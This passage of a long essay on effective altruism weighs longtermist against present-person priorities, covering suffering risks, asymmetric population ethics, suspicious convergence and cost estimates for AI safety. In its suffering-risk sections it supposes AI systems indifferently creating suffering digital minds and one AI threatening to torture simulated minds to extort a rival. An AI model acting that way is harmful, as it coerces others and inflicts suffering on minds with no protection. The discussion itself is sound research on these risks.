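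The case for moving money from survival to flourishing depends on how value grows. If value increases in proportion to the resources we use well, a future where people live wonderfully on Earth but leave the rest of the galaxy empty achieves almost none of what was possible. If extra good lives add less and less value once there are enough of them, the same future may be close to the best. Someone who takes the second view has much less reason to move the money, even if they care about every future generation.

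A further objection is that our influence may fade. If we persuade people to adopt better values today and their grandchildren discard them, little has changed in the long run. Barnett mentions that people who expect nearly all our effects to fade could treat helping the present generation as their best guess at how to help the future. Longtermists and people who count only the living would then choose many of the same projects, though for different reasons. The possibility of lock-in matters here because lock-in would make some of our effects last. It makes mistakes more dangerous, but it also gives people who improve values or institutions beforehand a chance to shape the long-term future.

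In March 2025, five months before the series appeared, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether to prioritise preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive. In a symposium that week, MacAskill gave the advice discussed earlier, that longtermists should leave more of the work on extinction to people who would pay for it out of self-interest.

MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards something close to the best future, rather than choosing an ideal future now. Viatopia would probably require peace, some protection against anyone seizing power, and enough openness for people to find out where they had been wrong. Someone who counts only people alive today would also want peace and protection against a seizure of power, but might see less point in openness if life was already going well.

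### Work that mostly longtermists want

This argument supports several kinds of work that people focused on the present seldom ask for. These include giving people time and institutions to reflect on their values before they make permanent choices, agreeing on rules for settling space, and deciding what standing digital minds should have. The Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)* (2025) also covers the character of AI systems and moral trade, in which people with different values each concede things the other cares about more.

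One reply is that people who may live for centuries have a personal stake in how long an oppressive government lasts. This reply has some merit. A person with another 1,400 years to live could expect to spend about 48 of them under the oppressive government that has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and nearly all 1,400 under the one that almost never collapses. The more durable government would be about 29 times as bad for her, compared with less than twice as bad over an ordinary lifespan.

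However, a longer life doesn't by itself shift her priorities from survival to quality. Making the rest of her life 1% better is worth about as much to her as lowering her chance of dying now by one percentage point, whether she has 40 years left or 1,400. But a longer life does mean that problems which take a century to appear would fall within her lifetime. Those problems matter less to her if, like many people, she cares much less about her distant future than about the next few decades.

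The reply works best for reflection. A woman who expects to be alive in 2500 knows that she may want different things by then, so she has good reason to oppose anyone who would permanently fix the world's values, even if they chose the values she holds now. She would also want to be able to leave or change any institution she had to live under for that long. But she might be satisfied with freedom for people like her, without asking whether society was making a terrible mistake about someone else.

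Her interest in space is weaker. About half the people with an average of 1,400 years left would still be alive in 1,000 years, so she might well see the early settlements. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that independent groups setting out in different directions might never be able to coordinate again, and she would want rules that stopped them attacking each other. But she could never use more than a tiny part of a galaxy. Her life would be almost the same whether the rest went to flourishing societies or stayed empty, while for many longtermists that difference is most of what is at stake.

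On digital minds, her interests may even conflict with longtermist priorities. She needs laws that protect minds running on computers if she hopes to upload herself, but otherwise she might live better in a world where digital minds worked for people and had no rights. The present-person view gives her no reason to object on behalf of digital minds that don't exist yet. Longtermists who think those minds matter morally would see a future built on their mistreatment as an enormous loss, even if everyone now alive were delighted with it.

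Moral trade could settle some of these conflicts. Someone who mainly wants a long and safe life on Earth could give up her claim to distant galaxies in return for very little, and a longtermist would gladly accept that trade. Such trades would work for space if both sides could rely on the agreement for long enough, but digital minds that don't exist yet can't bargain for themselves.

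## Suffering risks

If digital minds can suffer and nobody protects them, the future could be worse than one with no minds. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the danger of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering in Earth's history. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those suffered severely, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million for each person alive today.

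A suffering risk doesn't have to be an existential risk. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so humanity would still have achieved nearly all it could.

The 2017 definition also covers futures that many people would call a success. Suppose our descendants settle a million planets, each with as much suffering as Earth has now. The total would vastly exceed all past suffering. The Center now compares the suffering an event would cause with the amount we should expect in the future anyway. This may exclude the million planets, but deciding what counts then requires a forecast of the whole future.

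### Indifference, threats and cruelty

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of a large project, suffering that someone causes on purpose, and suffering that arises naturally. Advanced AI could cause the first two.

An AI with no interest in suffering might build robot workers, factories and supercomputers that simulate past versions of Earth for research. Some of the programs involved might be conscious, and if painful experiences made them even slightly more useful, the AI would have no reason to avoid causing that pain. Natural selection, which also takes no account of suffering, produced animals that feel pain because pain helped their ancestors survive. It produced pleasure too, and the Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that an indifferent AI might create happy minds by accident. But it argues that anyone who cares somewhat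 more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness should still expect the harm to outweigh the benefit.

Threats are a different problem, because they can work only if the target cares about what is threatened. Suppose two AI systems compete for the same resources, and one has learned from its developers to care about the welfare of other minds. The other can threaten to create a billion minds in agony unless the compassionate system gives way. This threat would not work on a system that cared only about making steel. If the compassionate system refuses, perhaps because it thinks its rival is bluffing, the rival might carry out the threat to make its next one believable. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks several kinds of deliberately caused suffering are among the largest suffering risks in expectation.

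A human ruler could also cause suffering on this scale. The lasting dictatorships discussed earlier would be far worse under someone who enjoyed cruelty or wanted to punish enemies forever. Tyrants today can torture only people they capture, but a future tyrant with enough computers might be able to create new victims and copy them.

### When the victims are alive today

Nearly all of these victims would be minds that don't exist yet, so the present-person view gives suffering risks very little weight. Yet a 1% chance of a future with 10¹⁶ tormented minds means a hundred trillion victims in expectation. Very long lives would hardly change this, because if people alive today lived to see such a future, only their own distress at it would count.

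The exception is a future in which people now alive are among the victims. Sotala and Gloor start from the common idea that some fates are worse than death. They cite a study of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that incontinence, relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed would each be worse than death. People can be wrong about how they would feel in such a state, but some who are in one choose euthanasia where it is legal.

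An indifferent AI would probably have no reason to keep people alive in terrible conditions. A hostile one might, because it could use them as hostages against anyone who cared about them. A cruel ruler might want to keep enemies alive to go on punishing them.

Life-extending medicine gives people alive today a reason to hurry, but it would also make suffering risks much worse for them, because torment could last far longer. Suppose a successful launch would give the average person 1,400 good years, and a year of torment is as bad as a good year is good. Forty years of torment would then be only slightly worse than extinction, because the person would lose the equivalent of 1,440 good years instead of 1,400. With 1,400 years of torment, she would lose the equivalent of 2,800. On the present-person view, one percentage point of that risk is as bad as two points of extinction risk, or more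 if torment is worse than ordinary happiness is good.

### Bad lives count, missing lives don't

Other person-affecting views can give suffering risks much more weight. The asymmetric view, for example, counts miserable future lives but not missing happy ones.

Suppose that only deaths and miserable lives count, and that a death is as bad as a miserable life. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk saves 82 million living people in expectation. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of a future with 10¹⁴ miserable lives prevents 100 million such lives in expectation. On these assumptions, the suffering risk ranks higher, even though the extinction risk is ten thousand times as likely.

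Any long future will contain some bad lives. If happy lives can never make up for them, as on this simple version, we may have reason to want humanity to end. Antinatalists accept that extinction would be better than survival, but few others do. McMahan, who named the asymmetry, has since tried to discredit it. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) answers what she considers his two most compelling arguments.

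In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) tries to keep the asymmetry without encouraging extinction. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that only justify doing it. Suppose we could create two people with good lives, along with a third whose life would be slightly bad. The happiness of the first two can't require us to create anyone, but it may justify creating all three.

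In the paper based on the same work, Thomas develops four versions of the asymmetric view. On the "soft" versions, happy new lives can also justify a loss to people who will exist whatever we do, and on the "hard" versions they can't. The versions also differ over choices that change who will exist. On the "wide" versions, we should prefer a better-off group to a different group whose lives would be good but not as good, and on the "narrow" versions we don't have to.

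Thomas then compares three policies. If we do nothing, humanity will probably have a great future of 10²⁰ good lives, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a drab future, in which the same number of people have lives that are on average barely worth living. We could instead remove either the chance of extinction or the chance of the drab future, with the same burden on people alive today. If the drab future contains enough bad lives, all four versions rule out doing nothing. The soft versions permit either remedy, while the hard ones require us to prevent the drab future, so none requires us to prevent extinction.

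This gives some support to the claim that "Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes", the title of an essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023). But in Thomas's example, extinction only means that there are no future generations, and people alive today would have to make sacrifices to prevent it. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the eight billion people alive today, and all four versions count those deaths. A person can therefore accept the asymmetry and still have a strong reason to prevent extinction by AI.

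### How much happiness would make up for it

Longtermists also disagree about suffering risks, even when they all care about every future generation. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering symmetrically, so they think 10²⁰ miserable lives are as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. Sotala and Gloor point out that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical suffering if it came with even more happiness. Others want to help the worst off first, or think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Some think happiness is only the absence of suffering, which would make creating new happy people pointless unless it relieved somebody's suffering.

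The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "exchange rate" for how much happiness a person thinks is needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. Preventing extinction is good by that person's values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than their exchange rate. Some prominent effective altruists have told the Center that they expect a ratio of a million to one. At that ratio, a person could give suffering a thousand times as much weight as happiness and still want humanity to survive. The Center thinks a million to one is far too high given how little we know about the future, though it agrees that the ratio is probably above one.

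One argument for a high exchange rate starts from the very repugnant conclusion. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, a world of blissful people is worse than a world that combines a vast population in torment with a far larger one whose lives are barely worth living. Giving suffering ten times the weight of happiness doesn't avoid this conclusion, because we can make the larger population ten times larger. We can avoid it by saying that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. But any long future will probably contain some torture, so this would make humanity's survival bad in almost every realistic case, which many people will find at least as hard to accept as the very repugnant conclusion.

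Even longtermists who think the future will be bad on balance have reasons not to hasten extinction. Anyone who tried would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and make enemies of nearly everyone. The Center urges people who want to reduce suffering risks to cooperate with those who want humanity to have a long future. It adds that people who are unsure of their values have reason to keep humanity's options open.

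A longtermist might also have no idea whether the future will be good on balance. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus finds that a strong form of this uncertainty makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. A longtermist this uncertain might give to the same charities as a donor who cares only about people alive today.

### Five points less extinction

Knutsson (2025) points out in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction* that measures that reduce one risk may increase another. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 79% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of a future full of suffering. A new alignment technique then makes AI systems better, but still imperfect, at learning what people value. Some systems that would have killed everyone now aim for a world with conscious minds in it but treat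 those minds terribly.

The technique lowers the chance of extinction to 15%, and raises the chance of the good future to 83.5% and of the suffering future to 1.5%. Suppose that each future in which humanity survives contains 10¹⁴ lives, all good in the good future and all miserable in the suffering future, and that the misery begins after everyone now alive has died. Suppose also that a miserable life is as bad as a good life is good, except where a position gives suffering extra weight.

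| Position | Use the technique? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Present-person view | Yes | It saves 410 million living people in expectation |
| Longtermist who weighs happiness and suffering equally | Yes | It adds 4.5 trillion good lives and 500 billion miserable ones |
| Longtermist who gives suffering ten times the weight | No | The extra misery outweighs the extra happiness |
| Asymmetric view on which good lives never count | No | 500 billion miserable lives outweigh 410 million people saved |
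| Thomas's two soft versions | Optional | The good lives justify the technique but don't require it |
| Thomas's narrow, hard version | Yes | The good lives offset the miserable ones, so the living people saved decide the matter |
| Thomas's wide, hard version | No | The average future life becomes slightly worse |

The last three rows apply Thomas's formulas to this case. On the narrow, soft version, we first add the 410 million people saved to the 500 billion extra miserable lives, which count as negative, and get about −500 billion. The 4.5 trillion extra good lives can cancel that total but can't create a reason to use the technique, so we may use it or not. On the narrow, hard version, the good lives cancel only the miserable ones, which leaves the people saved as a decisive reason to use it.

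The wide, hard version gives the opposite answer if using the technique changes who is born later, as nearly any major policy would. If a good life scores 1 and a miserable life −1, the technique lowers the average score of future lives from 0.975 to about 0.965. Across so many lives, that small drop outweighs the benefit to people alive today.

Someone who gives suffering 20 times the weight of happiness would also reject the technique, though she would still want humanity to survive. Without the technique, the good future is 79 times as likely as the bad one, which is more than the 20 times she requires. But the technique adds only nine good futures for each bad one, which is too few. She would accept it if it added 79 for each bad one. Whether someone will support a safety measure therefore depends on which futures it makes more likely, as well as on whether she thinks the future is worth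 having.

On the strictest asymmetric view, the technique would be acceptable only if it raised the chance of the suffering future by less than about 0.0004 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the side effects of alignment research that precisely.

### What each position would fund

A donor who counts only people alive today would put most of her AI safety money into general alignment research, since the most obvious danger to her is a powerful system whose goals give no weight to her survival. A longtermist who weighs happiness and suffering equally would probably do much the same. A suffering-focused longtermist would worry more about systems that are almost aligned. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends "worst-case AI safety", which tries to make the worst failures less likely before trying to get everything right. For example, designers might try to make a system shut down when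 its goals become corrupted, even if that makes it less useful.

The suffering-focused longtermist might also oppose some projects that could matter enormously to other longtermists, such as the refuges discussed earlier. The Center notes that disaster shelters could make the future worse if the survivors rebuilt a civilisation with worse values and fiercer arms races.

One focus of the Center on Long-Term Risk has been preventing conflict between AI systems, and in January 2020 it published a research agenda on the subject by Jesse Clifton. One idea is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it would take threats against something harmless as seriously as threats against its real goals. For instance, an AI might treat the destruction of a worthless object as if it were harm to people. A rival would then threaten the object, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried out the threat. For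 this to work, the rival would have to believe that the AI really cared about the object.

People alive today would also benefit if AI systems could settle disputes without fighting, especially if governments relied on those systems in a war. The Center argues that making powerful systems more cooperative is valuable to everyone concerned with the long-run future. The value depends on the method, because an AI that can prove it will keep its promises may also be able to prove that it will carry out its threats.

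The positions differ most over digital minds. Both kinds of longtermist would want laws against creating minds in pain, while a donor who counts only people alive today has no reason of her own to fund campaigns for such laws. But the two kinds of longtermist could disagree strongly about a permanent ban on all conscious AI. A longtermist who values happy digital lives could see the ban as losing most of the future's potential value. One who accepts the asymmetry would see no loss in the absence of those lives, and might think the ban was the safest way to prevent miserable ones.

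### How likely, and who could prevent it

The most common doubt about suffering risks is that they are too improbable to deserve much attention. Sotala and Gloor argue that these risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. But the surveys of AI risk discussed earlier covered deaths, extinction and loss of control, so they provide little evidence of how likely experts think astronomical suffering is.

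The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that suffering could arise in many ways and only one of them has to happen. If ten independent scenarios each had a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 5%. However, these scenarios aren't independent, because most of them require powerful AI and enormous numbers of conscious digital minds. If computers can't be conscious, almost none of these scenarios could happen, and adding more to the list would barely raise the overall chance.

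Very good futures may also be more likely than very bad ones, because many people will try to bring about the good ones and hardly anyone will want the bad ones. This argument seems right for suffering that somebody has to intend, but weaker for suffering that is a side effect. Few people want farm animals to suffer, but demand for cheap meat has led to factory farming on an enormous scale.

Some people accept that the danger is real but doubt that anyone can do much about it now. The Center thinks avoiding very bad futures may be easier than reaching an excellent one. It also expects some easy opportunities, because so few people have worked on the problem. But researchers can't yet test how superintelligent systems would bargain with each other, and a mistake about threats or near-miss alignment could make things worse. The case for funding research on these questions seems stronger than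 the case for acting on any particular answer.

Ordinary alignment work may already reduce some suffering risks. If humane people control an AI that does what they intend, they can tell it not to create suffering minds. Someone who funds alignment only to protect people alive today would then reduce these risks too. Alignment wouldn't help if the person in control were cruel, and it might not stop a rival from making threats.

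Sotala and Gloor suggest that people who disagree about which risk matters more look for work that reduces one without increasing the other. In the example above, developers might add a safeguard that turned the extra half-point of suffering futures into good ones, which would make the answer yes in every row of the table.

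## When agreement looks too convenient

Suppose a donor funds AI safety for the sake of future generations, then comes to think that only people alive today count, and goes on funding exactly the same projects. She may be right to. But she picked those projects from everything she could have funded because she thought they did the most for the distant future. It would be quite a coincidence if they also did the most for people alive today.

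*Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (Lewis, 2016) illustrates the problem with two imaginary donors. Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor tells him that she mainly wants to improve human welfare, and Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too. Few people would believe him, because there are thousands of ways to improve human welfare and he found this one while looking for the best way to promote the arts.

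Lewis grants that what is good for one worthwhile aim tends to be fairly good for others, so Eleanor should think slightly better of the opera as a way to improve welfare after hearing that it is best for the arts. But she would learn much more by looking for whatever does most for welfare and checking whether it is the opera.

### Why the winners differ

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains why the tallest basketball players aren't the best ones, although height helps. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. Ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people vary), and about 500 are three above. Probably none of the ten is also two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but about 11 of the 500 should be. The richest person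 will therefore probably come from the larger group, even though intelligence always helps.

Something similar can happen with safety projects. Suppose a donor can spend $1 billion on one of the five projects below. The figures are illustrative but consistent with two facts from earlier. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points saves 82,000 living people in expectation, and malaria nets save a life for roughly $4,500.

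| Project | Cut in extinction risk, in percentage points | People alive today saved, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0.010 | 820,000 |
| Tests of new AI models | 0.008 | 960,000 |
| Early warning of pandemics | 0.002 | 660,000 |
| Protection for power grids and water supplies | 0.001 | 330,000 |
| Malaria nets | 0 | 220,000 |

The two columns are closely correlated (about 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). Even so, a longtermist should choose alignment research, while someone who counts only people alive today should choose the tests, because they also prevent smaller disasters. Neither loses very much by accepting the other's choice, since the longtermist gives up a fifth of the possible reduction in risk and the other donor gives up about 15% of the lives they could save. Both projects are good on both views, but neither is best on both. People who say that the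 views agree often don't make clear whether they mean that the same projects are good on both views or that the same project is best.

The more options there are, the less likely it is that one will come top on both measures. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, used simulations to work out how strongly two normally distributed measures must correlate for there to be an even chance that the same item comes top on both. The correlation has to be about 0.66 with five items, 0.78 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred. So with five projects and a correlation of 0.88, we would usually expect one project to win on both measures, and the table is a slightly unlucky case. With a hundred projects and the same correlation, we would usually expect two different winners.

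It isn't very surprising, then, if people with either view pick AI safety from a short list of broad causes. It would be much more surprising if they picked the same grants from the hundreds that an AI safety funder could make. Lewis noticed that people who called animal charities the best way to improve the far future usually recommended the same ones as people who cared only about animals now, though their different aim should have led them to different charities. The donor who gave up longtermism should likewise expect to change something, perhaps moving money from refuges to protection against cyberattacks, and she has reason to recheck her thinking if nothing changes.

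Lewis adds that one option is more likely to be best for both the near and the distant future if a few options are far better than the rest. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* relies on this idea. AI safety may be such an option if the danger is large and money can reduce it cheaply, but that has to be shown with evidence about the danger and the costs.

### Who noticed the agreement, and when

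Oliver's enthusiasm for the opera doesn't make him wrong, and Lewis warns against dismissing an argument just because the person making it is biased. But Lewis thinks we should trust a committed person's summary of the evidence less than a neutral person's. We can look for bias by asking which belief came first. If people who discover the opera before they think about human welfare often say that donating to it is best for both the arts and welfare, and people who start with welfare rarely do, then at least one group is probably biased.

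By this test, the evidence for the convergence claim is mixed. MacAskill and Zabel were already committed to longtermist work when they wrote that the two concerns largely overlapped. Nanda was skeptical of total utilitarianism, but he worked full-time on AI risk and had an obvious interest in finding that his work was worthwhile on other views. Yglesias had less at stake. *A case against strong longtermism* (2022) was probably also written with less at stake. It rejects strong longtermism but still calls for people with many different values to form an "overlapping consensus" on fighting existential risk. Support from a critic is better evidence than another endorsement from a longtermist. But it suggests only that the risk matters on many views, not that reducing it is the best use of money on all of them.

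The claim is also useful for recruiting. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander uses it to pitch existential risk to newcomers without a philosophical premise that many of them would reject. In *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland says this agreement feels to him like suspicious convergence. He later told Alexander that the pitch seemed somewhat dishonest, given how unclear it was whether present lives alone could justify prioritizing existential risk.

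Lewis admitted that he couldn't think of good examples of suspicious reasoning among people who worked on the far future, and suspected his own bias might explain this. A reader of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* on the forum LessWrong offered an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky had created the forum partly to convince people that research on safe AI was the best use of resources, and arguments there seemed to reach that conclusion wherever they started. The reader didn't necessarily disagree with it.

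This pattern can have innocent explanations. The person who ran Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, replied to Lewis that she was deeply unsure which cause was best. But because of her job, people kept asking her to defend the fight against extreme poverty, including as a way to improve the far future. An audience could easily mistake a speaker doing her best to defend an assigned position for someone rationalising. She also thought that people who kept defending one position could come to believe it more than they should. Researchers and executives at AI companies are often in the same situation.

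### A calculation that came late

Effective altruists had been treating extinction as a priority for years when *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimated the cost of preventing it per living person saved. Lewis knew of no earlier estimate. Bostrom had discussed the interests of existing people in 2003 but did not estimate the cost of saving them.

Lewis assumed that extinction would deprive each of 7.6 billion people of an average of 32.5 years of life. He put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1% over the century, spread evenly across the years, and assumed that a programme costing $1 billion a year would lower it to 0.99%. Each year's spending then saves about 330,000 years of life in expectation. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

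Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives only about $3,000. The average is probably higher because Lewis gave the model a range of values for its inputs. In some runs the money achieves very little, so the cost per year of life is extremely high, which raises the average. For a donor who wants to save as many years as possible with a fixed sum, $3,000 is the more useful figure.

Saving an average person would then cost nearly $100,000. That is far less than the millions of dollars at which the US government values a life, and Lewis says even his higher figure compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries. But it is more than 20 times what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. He concluded that reducing extinction risk was a good buy for someone with a person-affecting view but unlikely to be the best one, adding that "we should be suspicious if it were".

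Lifland estimated that AI safety could save a living person for $375, less than 1/250 of Lewis's figure. Both calculations count only present lives, so moral philosophy doesn't explain the gap. Lifland assumed ten times as much risk as Lewis did and a cost of $3 billion to remove a hundredth of it, where Lewis assumed $100 billion over a century. Lewis had deliberately chosen cautious figures, and he said that people with a person-affecting view might reasonably conclude that preventing extinction was the best use of money if they thought the risk was higher or easier to reduce.

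The late date of these calculations is a reason to check their assumptions carefully, especially about how much risk a given sum removes, but not to ignore the results. Lewis's estimate is more believable because it didn't support the strongest claim he could have made for the cause.

### Why the agreement could be real

Oliver has no good explanation for why the opera should be the best way to improve human welfare. People who worry about AI can explain their agreement, since an event that killed everyone alive would also prevent all future generations. *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) gives the example of someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. She might fund galleries, but she should also pay attention to ways the world could end, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy art. Oliver could accept the same argument because he cares about the opera.

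A longtermist could have predicted this overlap without studying any particular project, because extinction is one of the clearest ways events this century could change the distant future. This explains why measures against extinction do well on both views, but it isn't a reason to expect the two views to agree about refuges, values or the rights of digital minds.

Agreement is also more likely while spending on prevention is low, because the cheapest measures are still available. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) say the standard case for longtermism focuses on a small set of risks and the value of reducing them further at present. One reader of Lifland's post cited estimates in which AI safety saved the lives of people alive today at a lower cost than GiveWell's charities, but only for roughly the first $3 billion. By those estimates, a donor who counts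 only people alive today would do better to fund malaria nets after that point.

The best evidence that the agreement is real would come from people who looked for ways to help the living and independently arrived at longtermist priorities. This has happened to some extent with pandemics. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* reports that when Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, looked for government policies that would do good in the near term, it ranked better planning for risks such as pandemics very high. The paper adds that the idea would have looked extremely cost-effective if the charity had accepted Ord's estimates of the risk. There is less evidence of this kind for AI safety, whose benefits are much harder to measure.

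Even committed longtermists don't expect complete agreement. Greaves and MacAskill believe, but don't argue, that some options close to the best overall are not close to the best for the near future. If they are wrong, we could find the best options by looking only at the next hundred years, and longtermism would make little difference to what anyone did.

### When the profitable choice saves the most lives

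Lewis's list of suspicious claims includes one from enthusiasts for anti-ageing research, who want to live longer themselves and say the research is also one of the best ways to help others. We should be at least as wary when the head of an AI company says that launching a powerful system soon would make a lot of money and also save more living people than any other plan.

As with extinction, the connection here is real. People will pay for medicine that works, so a company can grow rich by saving lives. Bostrom made a version of the argument in 2003, before today's AI companies existed, so it would be unfair to treat it as an excuse that businesses invented.

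But the most profitable launch date is unlikely to be the best one for people alive today. Profits depend on launching before competitors, who may be only a few months behind. If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people alive today would do best to wait about 11 years, and a company that waited that long would probably have no business left. Its shareholders would face the same risk of death as everyone else, but they would receive far more of the profit from launching early.

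Someone whose only aim was to save as many living people as possible would consider malaria nets, research on ageing and faster clinical trials as well as AI. She would also ask whether a new coding assistant brought any of those treatments closer. An executive who has made these comparisons and can say what level of risk would make him stop deserves more trust than one who mentions sick people only when somebody proposes a delay.

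People who favour caution can have convenient beliefs too. Safety researchers are paid to work on the danger they warn about, and a leading company may benefit from a new law that slows its rivals. In both cases, Lewis would advise examining the argument anyway and giving less weight to the speaker's confidence.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Lewis thinks most people should be uncertain about population ethics. Suppose an official gives 60% credence to the present-person view and 40% to longtermism combined with an impersonal view, and is considering two proposals. One funds safety research that would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19% without delaying superintelligence. The other would delay superintelligence by ten years, which would lower the risk only to 17%.

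Under the assumptions we used for slowdowns, the research adds 14 years to the life expectancy of people alive today and also improves humanity's chance of survival, so it is worth having on both views. The delay reduces the life expectancy of people alive today by about 33 years, from 1,120 to 1,087, but raises the chance that humanity reaches the launch and survives it from 80% to about 82%. So the official should reject the delay on the present-person view and accept it on the longtermist one.

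She could try to maximise expected value across the two views by multiplying what is at stake on each by her credence in it. This requires a common unit, such as years of life. The delay would take about 270 billion years from people alive today and, on the lower of Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates, give future people about 159 trillion. She should then accept the delay even if her credence in longtermism is only 0.2%, so a view she almost entirely rejects would determine her choice because it involves larger numbers.

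She could instead scale the two views so that the difference between immediate extinction and a perfectly safe launch today counts equally on both. The delay then loses about 2.4% of that difference on the present-person view and gains about 2.2% on the longtermist one. She should accept the delay only if her credence in longtermism is above about 52%, so at 40% she should refuse. Neither view implies a choice of scale, but that choice matters far more here than whether her credence is 30% or 50%. On both scales she should fund the research if the price is reasonable, but on the first she should be willing to pay much more for it.

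A moral parliament avoids the need for a common unit. The official imagines an assembly with 60 delegates for the present-person view and 40 for longtermism, who debate, bargain and vote. They would all support the research, though they might argue about the budget. Lewis similarly says of his own estimate that if preventing extinction is good on a person-affecting view, even if it isn't the best option, it gains support in the parliament however many seats that view has. Alexander suspects that when people who worry about existential risk give to other causes, they are usually using something like a moral parliament informally, and haven't calculated that the other cause is better.

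In a simple majority vote, the ten-year delay loses by 60 to 40. Some versions of the parliament use a lottery instead, in which a proposal with 40 votes has a 40% chance of passing. This gives the majority a reason to bargain. A 40% chance of the ten-year delay lowers the life expectancy of people alive today by about 13 years and raises humanity's chance of survival by just under 0.9 percentage points. If the risk falls at a steady rate during the delay, a guaranteed four-year delay would lower life expectancy slightly less, by about 12.5 years, and raise the chance of survival slightly more, by just over 0.9 points. Both groups of delegates should therefore prefer the four-year delay to the lottery.

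The official could also divide her budget. Open Philanthropy has called this "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial resources behind each view it finds highly plausible. If she has $10 billion, she could give one manager $6 billion to spend for people alive today and another $4 billion to spend for the long-term future. Both might fund the safety research, or each might leave it to the other and fund something only their own view supports, such as malaria nets or refuges. They would do better to agree in advance on how to share the cost.

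Dividing the budget doesn't settle how long to delay superintelligence, because there can be only one arrival date. If the two managers paid for opposing political campaigns, the campaigns might cancel each other out. The managers could instead make a moral trade, which Lewis sees as promising whenever different causes partly overlap. For example, the longtermist manager could pay for research on ageing, and the other manager could support a delay of a few years in return.
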